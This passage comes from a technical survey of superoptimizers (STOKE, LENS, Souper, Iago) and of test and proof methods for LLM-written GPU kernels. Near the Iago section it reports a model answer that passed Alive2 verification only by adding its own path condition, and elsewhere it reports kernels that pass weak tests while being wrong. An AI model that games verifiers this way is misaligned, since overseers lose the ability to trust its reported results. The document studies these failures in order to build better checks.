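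A prover exposes the error regardless of which tests were used. STOKE translates both programs into formulas that represent each register as a row of bits and each instruction as a relation between the machine's states before and after it. It then uses an SMT solver to look for a starting state from which the two programs produce different outputs. One such state has the input 2<sup>32</sup>, for which the target returns 1 and the candidate returns 0. STOKE adds this input to the test suite. The suite now contains both 0 and 2<sup>32</sup>, which have different correct answers, so every candidate that ignores the upper half of its input fails at least one of these tests, and the search can reject it without another proof. The `popcntq` version passes the tests, and the solver finds no counterexample. 100 million calls to this version take 0.133 seconds, compared with 1.046 seconds for the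 compiled loop.

This target contains a loop, and the 2013 version of STOKE could not prove anything about loops. Later versions have a bounded validator that follows the loop for a limited number of iterations. With a bound of 8, it checks roughly the inputs that fit in 8 bits, so it would accept the `popcntl` candidate. It needs a bound above 32 to find the error. The default is 2. A bound of 64 covers every input here, but the running time grows exponentially with the bound. The counterexamples this validator finds are constant-bounded counterexamples in Jha and Seshia's theory.

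Another of the tool's examples, which computes parity, uses no prepared tests to guide the search. The counterexamples alone make up the suite.

### One input in four billion

Random inputs easily expose a program that ignores half of a number, but they are very unlikely to expose an error on a single input. Suppose the target returns 1 if its 32-bit input x equals k = 1,234,567,890 and 0 otherwise, while the candidate always returns 0. The chance that at least one of 32 random tests hits k is about 32/2<sup>32</sup>, or 7 in a billion. At 500,000 tests per second, random testing would take nearly two and a half hours on average to find k. With a 64-bit input, it would take more than a million years.

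The solver has to find an x for which the target's output is not 0. The formula contains the only solution in the condition x = k, so the solver can find it quickly with one query. But if the target compared a cryptographic hash of x with a constant, the solver would have to invert the hash and would probably never finish.

Adding k to the suite refutes the constant program but not every wrong candidate. A candidate that compares only the last 16 bits of x with those of k is right on k and has a 99.95% chance of passing 32 random tests. Other candidates may ignore any subset of the 32 bits. To refute all of these candidates, the suite needs k and the 32 numbers that differ from k in exactly one bit. All 32 are needed, because the number with bit i flipped is the only counterexample to the candidate that ignores only bit i. These 33 tests refute every wrong candidate of this form, which billions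 of random tests would not do.

STOKE's own benchmarks include a similar case. Twenty-five of them come from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks, and one of these 25 decides whether a number is a power of two. Only 32 of the 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers are, so a program that always answers "no" would fail a set of 32 random tests only about once in four million tries. Unless the test inputs for this benchmark were chosen specially, STOKE's search depended on the prover to rule that program out.

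### A cost function that changes during the search

Schkufza and colleagues point out that each added test changes the cost function, and therefore the search space. This does little harm, because a correct candidate has no wrong bits on any test, so its cost doesn't change and a proof never needs repeating. A wrong candidate's cost can stay the same or rise. But the balance between correctness and speed shifts, because STOKE sums errors over all tests. A program with one wrong bit on every input has an error cost of 32 with 32 tests and 64 with 64 tests, while its estimated running time has the same weight as before.

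The theory behind the random walk also assumes a fixed cost function, but adding a test changes it. There are finitely many inputs, so the additions must eventually stop, and from then on the theory guarantees that the walk visits low-cost programs most often. The changes matter little in practice, because the guarantee is for a run of unlimited length and STOKE gave each phase 30 minutes.

Schkufza and colleagues add that few failed proofs are needed before the suite predicts the prover's verdict reliably. That would matter to anyone who wants to use a growing suite in place of a prover, but the paper gives no evidence for it. It doesn't report the number of failed proofs on any benchmark, the final size of any suite, or how often a candidate that passed the refined suite went on to fail. The claim is plausible for their benchmarks, because most are short bit-manipulation programs, and comparing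 every output bit on 32 random inputs catches most mistakes in such code. But Solar-Lezama and colleagues counted from 3 to 655 rounds, so a low count on one set of programs is weak evidence of a low count on another. The claim also concerns candidates that come from random edits, so it is no evidence about a proposer that has learned which inputs the suite lacks.

### Counterexamples that are false alarms

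STOKE's prover treats 64-bit multiplication and division as uninterpreted functions, meaning it assumes only that equal inputs give equal results. Without this simplification, the solver failed to finish on formulas with two or more such operations, and some benchmarks have four.

A proof of equivalence under this simplification is still valid, because two programs that agree whatever function replaces multiplication also agree for real multiplication. But a counterexample may be false. Suppose the target computes a × b and the candidate computes b × a. The solver can pick a function f with f(3, 5) = 0 and f(5, 3) = 1 and report a = 3, b = 5 as a counterexample, although both programs return 15.

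The remedy is to run both programs on the reported input. If their outputs differ, the counterexample is real. If they agree, the solver has neither refuted the candidate nor proved it correct. Adding the input to the suite anyway would create a valid test, because the expected output comes from running the target, but the candidate would pass it, return to the prover, and perhaps get the same false alarm again. The argument that CEGIS must end doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each counterexample eliminates a candidate. Schkufza and colleagues don't describe a check of this kind, and their rule gives such a candidate a cost of 1, so STOKE can discard a correct optimization. Later versions give the solver a few more facts about multiplication, which removes some of the false alarms.

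### When a nearly right answer is useless

STOKE's synthesis phase failed on three of the 25 *Hacker's Delight* programs. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two. The correct output always has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns 0 is wrong by one bit per test. Its cost over 32 tests is 32, whereas a program with random 32-bit outputs has a cost of about 512.

A nearly correct program can score worse than that. The usual method subtracts 1, copies the highest 1 into every position below it, and adds 1. For 37, this gives 36, then 63, then 64. A candidate that lacks only the last addition returns 63, or 0111111, where the target returns 1000000. All seven bits are wrong, so the candidate gets a penalty of 7 on this test, while the constant zero gets 1. The other two failures have the same cause, a simple but completely wrong program whose output is only one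 bit off.

Counterexamples don't help with this, because the constant program already fails the tests. Adding tests eliminates wrong candidates that pass the existing ones, but it doesn't show which failing candidate is closest to a solution. On these three programs, STOKE still matched the compilers by skipping synthesis and starting the optimization phase from the target, which is already correct.

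### Running new tests only on the survivors

STOKE keeps only one current candidate, so it loses little work when a test is added. A superoptimizer that enumerates candidates systematically loses more. It saves work by grouping all partial programs that produce the same results on the tests. If no continuation leads from those results to the correct output, it can discard the whole group at once. In earlier tools of this kind, a counterexample changed the groups, and the search restarted from scratch.

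*Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) describes LENS, an algorithm that avoids the restart. LENS begins with a single test. When a program passes but the solver refutes it, the counterexample becomes a new test, which LENS applies only to programs that passed all the earlier ones. Suppose two partial programs give the same result on the first test but different results on the second. If the first result is a dead end, LENS discards both programs together, whereas a search that used both tests from the start would put them in separate groups and have to discover the dead end twice. More tests make each group more precise but slow the search, so LENS uses as few as it can at each point.

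LENS also searches backwards from the desired output, and it makes this feasible by treating every number as four bits wide. The solver therefore checks each candidate at four bits first, and if it passes, LENS checks it again at full width. A failure at four bits produces a new test, but if a candidate fails only at full width, LENS discards it and adds no test.

On 22 benchmarks that at least one of the compared methods could solve, LENS solved 20. A reimplementation of STOKE's random search solved 13, and succeeded on those in fewer than half of its 16 runs. Most of LENS's advantage came from parts other than selective testing. Without the backward search, LENS solved 13 benchmarks. Removing the four-bit trick as well reduced this to 12, and then removing selective testing reduced it to 11 and made the search roughly twice as slow. Only the random search solved the largest program for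 one of the two processors, so LENS does not replace it. Phothilimthana and colleagues got their best results, 29 of 32 benchmarks, by running several kinds of search in parallel and letting them exchange solutions.

Their system also changes which inputs count as counterexamples. It optimizes a few instructions at a time inside a longer program, and those instructions may never receive certain values. In one example, the preceding code always leaves 0 or 1 in a register, so the system can delete a later instruction that keeps only the register's lowest bit. A solver that checked only the fragment would reject the deletion because the register might contain 2. Phothilimthana and colleagues therefore have the solver compare the whole program before and after the change. If it finds a counterexample, they run the preceding code on that input and add the resulting state as a test for the fragment,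 so every test added this way is a state the fragment could actually receive.

### Two verifiers for loops

None of these tools could optimize a loop as a whole. One STOKE benchmark walks through a linked list and doubles each number. STOKE improved the loop's body but could not keep the pointer to the next element in a register between iterations, and its code was slower than gcc's.

Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017) extended the method to loops in *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* by using two verifiers. A bounded verifier guides the search, and a sound verifier, which never accepts an incorrect program, has to prove the final result. The bounded verifier can miss errors that appear only after many loop iterations, but the sound verifier keeps programs with those errors out of the output. Churchill and colleagues optimized 13 string functions from the C library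 of Native Client, a system that ran untrusted machine code safely inside the Chrome browser. The median speedup over Google's own versions was 25%, and the sound verifier proved each optimized function correct.

Tests can also help the prover. To compare two loops, a prover must know which points in them correspond, which is difficult when one loop handles several elements per iteration. Churchill, Padon and colleagues (*Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, 2019) run both programs on concrete inputs, match up the recorded steps, and use the match to build a single combined program that is easier to reason about. They used this method to verify a hand-optimized vector version of `strlen`, C's string-length function.

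### Learning which changes to propose

STOKE chooses its random changes uniformly, so in a bit-manipulation program it is as likely to try a floating-point instruction as a shift. In *Learning to superoptimize programs*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) instead trained a policy to choose the changes, using REINFORCE, the basic form of the policy-gradient update described earlier. Training minimizes the lowest cost reached during a run, divided by the cost of the starting program. A change gets credit only for improvements that come after it.

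On *Hacker's Delight* programs, uniform choices reduced the cost to 54% of its starting value on average in the test set. A learned distribution that was the same for every program reduced it to 32%. A neural network that was given the target's instructions improved on that by only 0.3 percentage points, even though it had 1.4 million parameters and the fixed distribution had 2,912. Nearly all the gain came from learning which instructions and edits are useful in this kind of code.

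Bunel and colleagues trained their policy on STOKE's cost function, with a weight on each of its two terms. The correctness term can come from a prover or from tests alone. With tests alone, a wrong program that passes counts as a full success, and training reinforces the edits that produced it. Even with a prover, the lowest-cost program of a run may be slightly wrong if the weight on correctness is too small. These errors can do only limited damage because the policy learns only how often to propose each kind of edit and each instruction. Those few thousand probabilities can't store the answers to a test suite or recognize a particular input, whereas a language model that writes the whole program, as in the later system SuperCoder, can do both.

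## Souper: a solver that proposes and checks replacements

STOKE finds candidates by random editing and uses a solver only to check them. Souper, described in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017), uses a solver both to propose and to check them. It works on the intermediate code of LLVM, the compiler framework behind the C and C++ compiler Clang. LLVM translates source code into this form, optimizes it, and then produces machine code, so one new optimization at this level can benefit many languages and processors.

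Souper handles only 51 integer instructions. For each integer that a program computes, Souper traces back through the instructions that produce it and stops at anything it can't model, such as a read from memory, a floating-point operation or a value from another function. The instructions it collects become the target. They contain no loops or memory accesses, so an SMT solver can decide whether a replacement matches the target on every allowed input, if the solver finishes in time.

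### One replacement and the condition it needs

Here is one of the paper's examples in ordinary notation, where a, x and y are signed 64-bit numbers:

| Part | Code |
|---|---|
| Target | r = (a == x) AND (a != y) |
| Path condition | x < y |
| Replacement | r = (a == x) |

Without the path condition, Souper finds nothing more efficient than the target. For instance, dropping the second comparison would be wrong when all three numbers are 5, because the target gives "false" and the replacement gives "true". But if the code sits inside a branch that runs only when x < y, that input can't occur. Any a that equals x must then differ from y, so the second comparison and the AND are unnecessary. A path condition shrinks the set X of allowed inputs, which permits more replacements.

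Souper also keeps track of facts from branches that have merged. For example, one function adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to a number, depending on the number's remainder when divided by 4, and returns the last two bits of the sum. The result is 3 on every branch, so Souper replaces the whole computation with that constant.

### How a solver wires a program together

Souper's original search builds on component-based synthesis, which Gulwani, Jha and colleagues describe in *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* (2011). The method starts from a fixed collection of operations, and a solver decides their order and where each gets its inputs.

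Their running example is a program that clears the rightmost 1 in a binary number, so that 12 (1100) becomes 8 (1000). The components are "subtract 1" and AND. Five whole numbers describe any program made from them: two give the line on which each component stands, and three give the source of each component input. The solver must put the components on different lines and may not use a value before the program has computed it. Only six programs meet these conditions:

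| Program | First line | Second line, which gives the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = x AND x | p − 1 | x − 1 |
| 2 | p = x AND x | x − 1 | x − 1 |
| 3 | p = x − 1 | x AND x | x |
| 4 | p = x − 1 | p AND p | x − 1 |
| 5 | p = x − 1 | p AND x | correct |
| 6 | p = x − 1 | x AND p | correct |

Suppose the test suite contains only x = 1, for which the right answer is 0. Every program except number 3 passes, and the solver might propose program 1. A second query searches for an input on which program 1 differs from the target. One such input is 12, where program 1 returns 11 instead of 8. With 12 in the suite, programs 1, 2 and 4 fail, so the solver's next proposal must be correct.

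The number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of components, but the formula that describes them grows only quadratically. Gulwani and colleagues' tool, Brahma, took between one second and 46 minutes on problems from *Hacker's Delight*. Sketch exceeded the one-hour limit on 9 of the 25 problems.

Souper adds components that widen or narrow numbers, because LLVM code mixes numbers of different lengths. It also searches in stages, looking first for a replacement with no new instructions, which can only be a constant or an existing value, then for one with a single new instruction, and so on. The first replacement that passes the check therefore uses the fewest new instructions. Sasnauskas and colleagues confirmed that Souper could solve 18 of the 25 problems, leaving out those that were too large or did not fit its instruction set. They found that it scaled less well than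 Brahma and attributed this to the extra components.

### Excluding a program or adding an input

Gulwani and colleagues describe adding the counterexample to the test inputs after a failed check, as in standard CEGIS. Sasnauskas and colleagues call their algorithm an improved version of that one, but they describe Souper as instead adding constraints that stop the solver from building the refuted circuit again. Their first query also requires only that the circuit match the target on some input, which the solver may choose.

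In the example above, this version could propose all four wrong programs before reaching a correct one. Excluding program 1 leaves programs 2 and 4 as candidates, although they compute the same function. Program 3 also remains a candidate because it matches the target on x = 0. If the refuting input is added to the suite, the solver needs only one wrong proposal before it reaches a correct program. Fitzgerald attributes the success of CEGIS to this effect in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, because a counterexample usually represents many other inputs that the candidate also gets wrong. In this example, x − 1 is wrong on every even number.

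Both versions return only verified programs. Excluding a program adds just one short condition to the query in each round, whereas adding an input adds another copy of the whole circuit. But only the version that adds inputs builds a growing test suite. A refuting input can reject other programs that make the same mistake in a slightly different way, which a list of excluded programs can't do, and it also works on candidates from a different search or model.

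The difference is greatest for constants. John Regehr, one of Souper's developers, gives an example in his blog post *Synthesizing Constants*. The target shifts a 32-bit number left by 8 places, right by 16 and left by 8 again. This sets the first and last eight bits to zero, so x AND C is equivalent if C has 1s in the middle sixteen positions and 0s elsewhere. Regehr describes a basic search that finds any C and x on which the two programs agree, checks that C on all inputs, and excludes it if it fails. The first step is almost no help, because every C works when x = 0. In the worst case, the search tries all 4.3 billion values of C.

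Regehr writes that Souper avoids much of this by also requiring C to work on a few fixed inputs, such as 0 and −1. Zero adds no information here, as in the rounding example, but −1 is all 1s in binary and so gives C directly. Fixed inputs don't give the answer this directly in most problems, but Regehr reports that they still help enormously.

In the comments, a reader suggests feeding each counterexample back as an input. Regehr replies that this "may well be better than what we do now" but needs experiments. For the mask, it would be better than excluding one constant at a time, because each counterexample would fix at least one more bit of C, so at most 32 would be needed.

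Regehr doubts that the suggestion avoids an exponential number of guesses in the worst case. He is right about candidates like the programs T<sub>a</sub> described earlier. Each is wrong on exactly one input, and no two are wrong on the same one, so adding an input also removes only one candidate.

### From wiring to enumeration

Souper later changed its search because the component method scaled badly, as Mukherjee, Kant and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataflow-based Pruning for Speeding up Superoptimization*. Its queries often timed out, and searching for instructions and large constants together missed some optimizations that it should have been able to find. The newer version lists possible forms of the replacement, such as x + C, and leaves only the constants to the solver. Mukherjee and colleagues call this last step a CEGIS loop and cite Gulwani and colleagues for it. This suggests,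 but does not prove, that Souper now keeps the refuting inputs.

The newer version also uses about 15 test inputs, some chosen by hand and some random, to reject candidates before any solver call. These inputs can eliminate a whole family of programs at once. For example, if the target is x² + 1 and the candidate is x + C, the two match on input 3 only if C = 7 and on input 1 only if C = 1. No constant satisfies both, so Souper can discard x + C without trying any value of C.

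For forms with missing instructions, Souper computes properties that every completion must share. For example, in the form x AND H, H stands for any further computation. When x is 3 (0011 in binary), the upper two bits of the result must be 0. The target x² + 1 returns 10 (1010 in binary), so no choice of H can be right.

Rules of this kind removed 65% of the solver calls. On 269,113 targets from a standard set of benchmark programs, they cut the total time from 33.8 hours to 14.5 and raised the number of successes from 10,095 to 10,892, because fewer searches ran out of time. The benefit of more test inputs levelled off before ten, and hand-picked values such as 0, 1 and −1 worked better than random ones. The benefit here is the number of candidates filtered out before a solver checks the rest, so the result does not show that ten tests would be enough without a solver.

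Path conditions can make prepared inputs useless. If a condition restricts a 64-bit number to values between 100,000 and 100,007, hardly any input chosen in advance will satisfy it. Souper discards the inputs that don't and leaves the checking to the solver, because using the solver to find suitable inputs would take up the time that testing is supposed to save.

### What Souper found

Sasnauskas and colleagues extracted 15,846 different fragments of up to five instructions from the Windows kernel, as compiled by Microsoft's Visual C++. With a limit of one minute per fragment, Souper found a more efficient replacement for 935 of them, or about 6%. One replacement changed "x shifted right by three places equals zero" to "x is less than 8". Visual C++ already implemented many of the optimizations but had not applied them, because other code still used the intermediate values. The team wrote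 general versions of 40 of the rest, checked them with a separate verification tool called Alive, and added them to the compiler. These additions made the kernel about 0.1% smaller.

Souper can also apply its replacements automatically during compilation. Sasnauskas and colleagues compiled Clang this way, allowing Souper only to replace computed values with constants. The resulting program was 4.4% smaller than the ordinary build but about 2% slower at compiling C++ code. Much of the reduction in size seems to have come from removing assertions, checks that stop a program if something has gone wrong, after Souper proved that many of them could never fail. In a build without assertions, the reduction fell from 2.9 megabytes to about 0.6.

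Sasnauskas and colleagues could not explain the slowdown but suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other optimizations. They did find out why seven of twelve programs in a separate set of benchmarks unexpectedly grew larger. The simpler code had led LLVM to copy more functions into the places that call them. A proof that two pieces of code are equivalent does not show which is faster, and instruction count is only a rough guide to speed, so a speed reward needs actual timings even when its correctness check is perfect.

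### Wrong results despite a proof

Programs optimized by Souper sometimes behaved incorrectly even though every replacement had passed the solver's check. Sasnauskas and colleagues observed three causes besides ordinary bugs in Souper.

Two of them involve undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the language does not specify. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. A compiler may therefore replace x + 1 > x with "true", because the comparison could be false only for that integer. On most processors, however, 2,147,483,647 + 1 wraps around to a negative number, and a literal translation of the comparison returns "false". A program that relies on this wraparound to detect overflow breaks when the compiler makes the replacement.

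Some applications execute undefined operations that LLVM happens to compile harmlessly until Souper exploits them. In other cases the application is correct, but an LLVM bug turns a well-defined computation into an undefined one. This bug has no visible effect until a later step, such as Souper, exploits the undefined behavior. Users can stop Souper from exploiting undefined behavior, which prevents some of the failures but not all.

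The third cause was a wrong answer from the SMT solver Z3, which the team found after one optimized program misbehaved. Z3's developers quickly fixed the bug. Souper writes its queries in a format that most solvers accept, so a second solver can check the first one's answers, although the team did not do this routinely.

When Sasnauskas and colleagues ran LLVM's tests on a compiler that Souper had optimized, 92 of about 17,000 failed. Every failure they inspected involved undefined behaviour in LLVM, and they believed this was the cause, but they conceded that the evidence was not strong. All the replacements that triggered failures used facts about merged branches, so a bug in that part of Souper could also be the cause.

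When a program has undefined behaviour, the solver's check is correct but excludes inputs on which people run the program. Ordinary tests include some of those inputs and can reveal the problem, so the finished program is still worth testing even when the verifier is complete.

### A language model proposes and a solver repairs

Souper is no longer under development. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *google/souper* listed the last code change as August 2024. The owner archived the repository on 30 October 2025, making it read-only, according to the notice on the project's page, *Souper*.

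The same month, at a meeting of LLVM developers, Souper's researchers presented Iago, a successor that uses a language model. Mukherjee and Regehr note in *Iago* that Souper needs about 24 hours on 128 processor cores to optimize the database program SQLite, which has about 54,000 lines of code. Souper spends most of that time on candidates with no chance of success. Iago instead gets a few plausible replacements from a language model and checks them with Alive2, a tool that uses Z3 to compare two pieces of LLVM code.

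The model's first attempts often had invalid syntax. Sending the parser's error message back to the model helped, and simple automatic corrections fixed other common mistakes. Mukherjee and Regehr then tried the same approach for wrong answers by sending the model the counterexample from Alive2. They reported that this "does not work, at all". Just asking the model to try again worked somewhat better.

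This result applies only to counterexamples used as advice. A solver that receives a counterexample as a constraint can't propose another program that fails on it, but a language model can ignore or misunderstand a counterexample in its prompt. The optimizer can still run every later candidate on that input and reject those that fail. The slides give no success rates for the feedback and mention only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models may make better use of it.

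When the model's candidate is rejected, Iago replaces the candidate's constants with blanks and runs a CEGIS loop, in which a solver looks for values that make the program correct. For example, if the model has written 42 where 2 is needed, the solver can find the 2. This can't repair a candidate with the wrong instructions, but Mukherjee and Regehr report that it produced more optimizations and more profitable ones. Alive2 verifies every final result.

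Iago found 7.4% fewer optimizations than Souper, but 35.7% of those it found were new. If "new" means that Souper had missed them, using both tools would find about a third more optimizations than using Souper alone. Iago is not guaranteed to find a replacement when one exists.

One of the model's answers passed verification without being a useful optimization. The target tested whether x AND (NOT y) equals 0, which is true when every 1 in x is also a 1 in y. The model proposed the simpler test x == y, which is wrong for x = 0 and y = 1. But its answer also included the path condition x == y, which makes both tests always true and the replacement formally valid. An optimizer can prevent this by taking only the replacement from the model's output and keeping the original program's path conditions.

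## Finding counterexamples and checking that they are valid

Souper can prove its replacements correct because it optimizes short pieces of integer arithmetic. Most code that language models optimize has loops, memory accesses and floating-point numbers, and in a GPU kernel thousands of threads work on the same memory. No solver can decide equivalence for such programs in general, so a growing test suite needs other sources of counterexamples. The table lists six, ordered by how much a developer learns when the search finds nothing.

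| Method | What a failure proves | What stays open if nothing fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded proof | The programs differ in the prover's model, and a real run can confirm it | Whatever the model leaves out, usually rounding | Seconds for most bugs, minutes to years for a full proof |
| Property checks | The kernel breaks a general rule, such as giving the same answer twice | Errors that break none of the rules | A few runs per rule |
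| Boundary inputs | The kernel is wrong on this input, if the input is valid | Errors away from the chosen edges | A few dozen runs |
| Mutation-guided tests | The same | Errors unlike the ones planted to choose the tests | Hours of preparation, then a few runs |
| Random fuzzing | The same | Errors on rare inputs | As many runs as the budget allows |
| Model-written inputs | The same | Anything the model overlooked | One or more model calls, then a few runs |

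The methods at the top don't always find the most bugs. Model-written inputs can expose more errors than random ones, but it is hard to know what the model has missed.

### Proving one output at a time

An ordinary test fixes one input and compares all the outputs. DIRIGO, the system presented in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026), instead fixes one position in the output array and uses a solver to check whether the two programs agree there for every possible input. Once the position is fixed, all the memory addresses and thread numbers become constants, and the solver only has to compare two arithmetic formulas. For GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, the formulas at any position would be max(x, 0) and x, which would differ for any negative x.

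One of the bugs they found shows why random tests fail here. A kernel should add 64 numbers by repeatedly adding one half of the list to the other, but its loop stops one step early, so it adds only 32. The next operation is GELU, a function that is almost zero for large negative inputs. With the benchmark's inputs, the full sum and the half sum are both so negative that GELU turns them into nearly zero. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the correct and buggy programs' results never differed by more than 0.0005, and the test tolerance was 0.01. A solver can look directly for inputs that make the sums larger.

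Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's test, and it found bugs in 600. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by reading memory before another thread had finished writing to it. The other 226 computed the wrong function, and DIRIGO confirmed each one by running both programs on the solver's input. It also reported 221 differences that it could not confirm. Some may be real, and others may be false alarms like those of STOKE's prover.

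DIRIGO usually found bugs quickly. It took a median of 18 seconds to record what the programs do and 1.9 seconds to search for a bug. Checking the first position was enough to find the bug in 218 of the 226 wrong functions. Ruling bugs out is much harder. DIRIGO checked every position for 1,646 kernels. With 40 threads, a full check would take less than an hour for an estimated 58% of the kernels in which it found no bug, but up to seven years for the slowest. Another 1,872 kernels used features that DIRIGO doesn't support.

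Even a full check by DIRIGO ignores rounding, because it treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. The one-pass variance formula that frontier models tend to use equals the safer formula in exact arithmetic, so DIRIGO would accept it. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) makes the same simplification because optimized kernels almost never match the original bit for bit. The paper's tool, Volta, took less than three minutes on each of its benchmarks, which include matrix multiplication and attention, the central operation of language models. Volta can compare two kernels, but it can't compare a kernel with a PyTorch program.

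Language models can also write the proofs. In *LARK* (2026), agents use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that kernels are equivalent to PyTorch programs. They verified nine of ten kernels from widely used software. In the tenth, they found a data race, an error in the timing of memory accesses. These proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead prove statements about the floating-point values themselves. Their proofs treat functions such as the exponential as unknown, so a result holds only if both programs compute the same exponential. Running 30 KernelBench problems on an ordinary workstation without a GPU took about 14 hours with one model and 9 with another. Requiring identical floating-point results would exclude many fast kernels, but Browne and colleagues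 were not trying to produce fast ones.

### Rules that any kernel should follow

Property checks look for violations of general rules. The most thorough example is the verifier in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, which has twelve checks, or "gates":

- Five cover ordinary accuracy: varied and extreme values, new array shapes, two tests of the order in which the kernel adds numbers, and three number formats.
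- One checks that a kernel given 16-bit numbers still keeps its running totals in 32 bits.
- One runs the kernel five times and requires identical bytes, and also checks that a new result doesn't overwrite an old one.
- Two cover special values. Infinities and NaNs ("not a number" values) must appear in the same places as in the original's output, and the kernel must treat extremely small numbers in the same way.
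- The last three cover gradients, the device that holds the output, and hardware limits.

The audit could not apply the gates for gradients and hardware limits to these kernels, so it used the other ten. Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check or failed to run. The 39.5% given earlier, or 1,043 kernels, includes only those with failures that would remain under any tolerance, such as output that changes between runs. One matrix multiplication kernel returned the same block of memory on every call, so each result overwrote the last. The paper attributes the kernel's recorded fourfold speedup to this memory reuse.

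However, 868 of the 1,043 kernels failed the check on infinities and NaNs, usually because they returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returned a NaN. Without that check, the figure falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. The paper argues that the check is fair because each kernel is offered as a replacement for a PyTorch module, and a NaN is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong. This is a good argument when the kernels are used in training, but failing the check does not make a kernel wrong if the allowed inputs contain no infinities or NaNs.

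The paper includes several controls to show that the verifier isn't too strict. The verifier rejects all nineteen kernels that the researchers broke on purpose and accepts the correct reference. It also accepts seven of the researchers' own kernels, although they had used six of these to set the tolerances. Their copy of KernelBench's standard test agreed with the original code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. That test accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted.

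The most informative control is a manual review of 31 kernels on which the two tests disagreed. The researchers judged 16 to be clearly broken and 8 to be wrong only under a strict tolerance, and they excluded 7 as out of scope. They drew this sample before applying their final filters, so the proportions don't apply exactly to the filtered results. Even so, the review shows that a strict checker's rejection should be reviewed before it becomes a permanent test.

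### Odd shapes and extreme values

Boundary tests use inputs at the edges of what a program should handle. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tried them on 15 correct kernels and 9 with deliberate mistakes of a kind that language models make. The tests varied the array shapes and number formats and compared each result with a 64-bit calculation. In about 1,440 runs, they caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added one more kernel of each kind, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

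Two of the faulty kernels compute softmax, which takes the exponential of every number in a row and divides each by the total. A GPU kernel processes a row in blocks of fixed size and must fill any empty places. The filler should be minus infinity, because its exponential is 0. One of them uses 0, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, every output should be 1/3, but this kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers fills its blocks exactly, so the mistake has no effect on such a row.

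*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing inputs for the larger collection of 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels. The table shows four of these methods.

| Inputs | Failures on faulty kernels | False alarms on correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
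| Mixed sizes, extreme values | 99% | 94% |

The regular sizes never exposed either softmax mistake. The boundary sizes exposed one of them in every run and the other in 62% of runs. However, the boundary sizes caught a faulty attention kernel in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed sizes.

The extreme values included infinities and NaNs. The checker counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference returned the same NaN, so it rejected nearly everything. A training reward based on these tests would be close to zero for both correct and faulty kernels.

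Ten planted mistakes are too few to show which tests are best. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapted eleven testing strategies to the same collection, and every strategy found all ten mistakes, even one with only five random inputs.

### Planting errors to choose the tests

Mutation testing makes many small changes to a correct program and records which inputs expose each one. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They swapped plus and minus signs, removed the barriers that make threads wait for each other, and cut off the last step of loops. For 7,384 of these faults, they found a valid input that exposed the error. KernelBench's five random inputs missed 16.9% of these detectable faults, including 8.7% of the arithmetic faults and 78.6% of the faults that reduced precision.

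Du and colleagues then used the greedy method for set cover to choose inputs that together expose as many faults as possible. Two inputs per problem exposed 98.0% of the faults, and a typical pair was one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. Pairs chosen using half of the faults exposed 94.8% of the other half, which suggests that the inputs catch general types of mistake. The measurements took about 30 hours on one GPU, and after that each new kernel needs only two runs.

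A kernel that passes could still contain an error unlike any of the planted ones. For example, the planted faults don't cover the GPU's special matrix hardware or mistakes that depend on two places in the code at once.

### Random inputs and inputs from a model

Li and colleagues tested 838 published kernels and found, as KernelBench's own trial had, that more random inputs of the same kind added very little. They rejected 177 kernels with five random inputs and 179 with 32, while the computing time rose from 25 to 87 GPU hours per thousand kernels.

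Random inputs from a much wider range detect more faults but cause false alarms. Du and colleagues rebuilt a fuzzer (a program that generates random tests) whose input values span six powers of ten. It detected 86.2% of planted faults but also rejected correct kernels 107 times.

They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write inputs for 1,154 faults that KernelBench's tests had missed. The results depended on what the model knew:

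| Source of the inputs | Faults exposed |
|---|---|
| Random fuzzer | 21.6% |
| Model told that tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| Model given a list of fault types and safe input sizes | 61.0% |
| Model shown ten of the actual faults | 57.3% |

Seeing actual faults helped less than a general description. Du and colleagues explain that the model fitted its inputs too closely to the examples. (The model with the list also had more attempts per problem, so its lead is partly due to that.)

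A kernel that passes all of a model's tests may still be wrong. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tests from the best generators rejected only about 60% of a varied set of wrong programs. Newer models, and models trained to write adversarial tests, may do better.

### Checks before an input joins the suite

Once an invalid test enters a growing suite, every later candidate has to pass it. If no correct program can pass, a CEGIS loop reports that no solution exists. In training, every program for that target gets zero reward, and the policy learns nothing. Each new input should therefore pass four checks.

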